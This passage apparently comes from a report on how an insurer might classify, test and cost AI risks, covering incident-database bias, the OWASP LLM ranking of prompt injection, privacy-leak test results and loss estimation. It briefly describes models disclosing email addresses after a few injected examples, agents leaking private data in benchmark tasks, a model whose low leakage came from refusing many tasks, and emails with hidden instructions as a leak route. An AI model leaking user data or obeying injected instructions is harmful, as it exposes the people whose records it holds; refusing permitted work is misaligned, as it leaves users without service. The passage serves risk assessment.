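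*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* describes a clearer case of full coverage that means little. Lambros and Wilson (2026), who wrote the paper, help lead OWASP's work on this list of risks in language-model applications. One automatic classifier they examined put every incident into a category because it never answered "out of scope", but a person checked a sample and found that about 38% of the incidents in it belonged in none. A fair test of Deloitte's scheme would have outsiders sort incidents that its writers had not seen, with "none of these" as a possible answer.

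Even a good test would depend on which incidents get into the database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters an incident must pass. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident.

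The chances of passing each filter multiply. Suppose a shocking answer from an American chatbot has a 90% chance of passing each one. Its chance of passing all six is 0.9^6, or 53%. If a biased credit model in a country where few people speak English has a 50% chance at each filter, its chance of passing all six is 1.6%. The database would then be about 34 times as likely to record the first event as the second. Many of the insurer's own enterprise risks would also rarely appear in the database, because an employee putting a medical file into a personal chatbot account rarely makes the news.

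Counting entries can also mislead because one entry may cover many cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched for cases in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Some covered large groups of users, so the 12 entries represented between 10,000 and 110,000 cases. Totals also rise as more people use AI. If reports double while use triples, and reporting habits stay the same, the harm per use has fallen by a third.

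Lambros and Wilson compared a risk ranking based on 6,639 incidents, mostly from databases of software flaws, with one based on a vote by about 29 practitioners. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but 12th by incidents, while misinformation ranked 13th in the vote but second by incidents. The weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement could be due to chance.

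Ignoring prompt injection would still be unsafe despite its low position. Lambros and Wilson suggest that fewer successful attacks reach the public record because companies already defend against it. New kinds of attack have hardly any record. For its 2026 list, OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. That seems reasonable given how incomplete the incident data is, though 29 people is a small group of voters.

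### From a named risk to a test

A company can't test for "enterprise risk", and it can't really test for "loss of privacy" until someone specifies how the loss would happen. Galdon Clavell and colleagues therefore separate a risk, which is the harm itself, from the mechanisms that can produce it. The insurer's customer records could leak through a pasted file, a badly set permission or an email with hidden instructions. The insurer can check for the first by monitoring uploads, the second by scanning permissions and the third by sending trial attacks.

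Deloitte's headings mix the two, so a manager has to separate them before planning tests. Otherwise the insurer may test one way of losing customer records and assume it has covered the whole risk.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues work through one risk, the leak of personal data, and give it a grade. The mechanisms include disclosure, in which a model reveals data from its prompt, and memorisation, in which it repeats data from its training. For disclosure, they used published results from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a collection of tests for language models. The model tested was GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, so the results illustrate the method but are not a guide to current models.

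The testers put email addresses in the model's prompt and counted how often it disclosed them. They made the test harder by adding examples of a model disclosing such data. Galdon Clavell and colleagues then converted each disclosure rate into a severity score from 0 to 5.

| Examples of disclosure in the prompt | Trials in which the model disclosed the data | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
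| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The worst severity determines the grade, which runs from A to E, so the model got an E. It also got a "systemic" flag because more than one result was serious.

The three rates average 45%, which doesn't match any situation the insurer would face. The model withheld the addresses when someone simply asked for them, but mostly disclosed them when someone added a few lines of text. The average also depends on which tests are included. Adding seven more easy tests with no disclosures would lower it to 13.5% without any change in the model.

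Grading by the worst result has the opposite weakness, because testers who try hard enough can probably get a result that earns almost any model an E. The insurer should therefore ask for the test conditions along with the grade.

The severity scale also involves judgement. Disclosure reaches the top severity at 60%, but memorisation does so at 30%. Galdon Clavell and colleagues reason that a user who typed in the data has some awareness of the exposure, whereas nobody expects data to emerge from a model's training. This is debatable when the user and the victim are different people. For example, a claims handler may know that a patient's record is in the prompt, but the patient doesn't. The researchers describe the thresholds as a first attempt.

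Newer systems also leak personal data, although their results aren't comparable with GPT-4's because the tests differ. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 5 leaked private information in 32.5% of tasks on a single run, and one using GPT-6 Astra did so in 45.0%. Over repeated runs, the share of tasks with at least one leak rose to 46.0% for the Claude agent and 54.1% for the GPT agent. The software around the model also affected the results, so a company needs to test the complete system it plans to use.

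Anyone measuring data leakage also has to decide whether to count tasks the agent refused. *Capable but Careless* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 had a fairly low leakage rate mainly because it refused many tasks. Suppose an agent refuses 80 of 100 tasks and leaks data in 10 of the other 20. It leaks in 10% of all tasks but in half of those it attempts, and the second figure matters more to a company that needs the work done. Among the agents that completed most of their tasks, leakage in attempted tasks ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

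### Putting a cost on a risk

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method Huwyler cites, uses the same two quantities as the earlier power-cut example: how often a loss happens and how much it costs each time.

To estimate how often leaks will occur, an insurer needs to know how often people will try the trick as well as how often it works, and a test measures only the second. Suppose a leak costs the insurer $50,000 and its chatbot behaves like GPT-4 with three examples. If two people a year try the trick, the expected loss is 2 × 0.84 × $50,000 = $84,000 a year. If somebody tries it once every ten years, the expected loss is $4,200 a year.

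The insurer's own records may not help much either. If it has used the chatbot for three years without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as one a year, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of three leak-free years. At $50,000 per leak, the expected loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to $50,000 a year.

The size of a loss is equally hard to estimate when a few cases dominate the total. Nine leaks at $10,000 and one at $2 million cost $209,000 on average. A company that has seen only the nine small ones would put the average at $10,000.

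Huwyler also suggests using such estimates to set reserves, for example at enough to cover losses in 95% of simulated years. This can leave reserves far too low for rare events. If the insurer's only risk is a 2% chance of losing $5 million, it loses nothing in 98% of years, so the method gives a reserve of zero even though the expected loss is $100,000 a year.

Outside data are scarce too. Huwyler notes that the usual catalogues of software flaws don't track how often models hallucinate or discriminate. Saeri and colleagues add that many AI risks have not yet caused any recorded harm, and that systems change too quickly for past incidents to predict future ones well. For example, the insurer's three years without an incident would be weaker evidence about future incidents if its supplier had replaced the model last month.

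Banks have been measuring such losses for longer. The Basel II Accord, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, defines operational risk as loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. *Managing the risks of generative AI*, a study in the *Journal of Operational Risk*, drew 36 risks from 76 articles and mapped its results onto the accord's four operational-risk categories.

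Most of the insurer's examples fit this division. The pasted medical file is a failure by people, the invented policy clause is a failure of a system, and the cloned voice is an external event. The supplier's price rise probably falls outside it, because Basel II's definition excludes strategic risk.

The mapping lets a bank record AI losses alongside its others, but it doesn't supply the missing loss amounts, because the study reviewed articles rather than losses. A bank's old records of system failures mostly concern problems such as broken servers and faulty payments, so they are little help in estimating how often a chatbot will invent a policy clause.

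Expert judgement can fill some of the gap, but it varies with who is asked. In *Navigating ethical minefields*, Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra (2025) asked 15 developers, 15 policymakers and 15 users how strongly 14 generative AI risks influence one another. The groups differed most on adversarial prompts, biased data and biased outputs. The insurer should therefore consult claims staff and lawyers as well as engineers, and ask them to estimate ranges for frequency and cost instead of rating their level of concern.

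Levels of concern don't help set priorities when people worry about every risk equally, as in Deloitte's survey. Rough estimates of annual cost can help. If the insurer thinks that invented policy clauses cost it $5,000 to $20,000 a year and cloned-voice fraud costs it $50,000 to $400,000, it can deal with the fraud first, even though both estimates are very uncertain. If the ranges overlapped, it could narrow the estimate for invented clauses fairly easily by checking a few hundred of the chatbot's answers.
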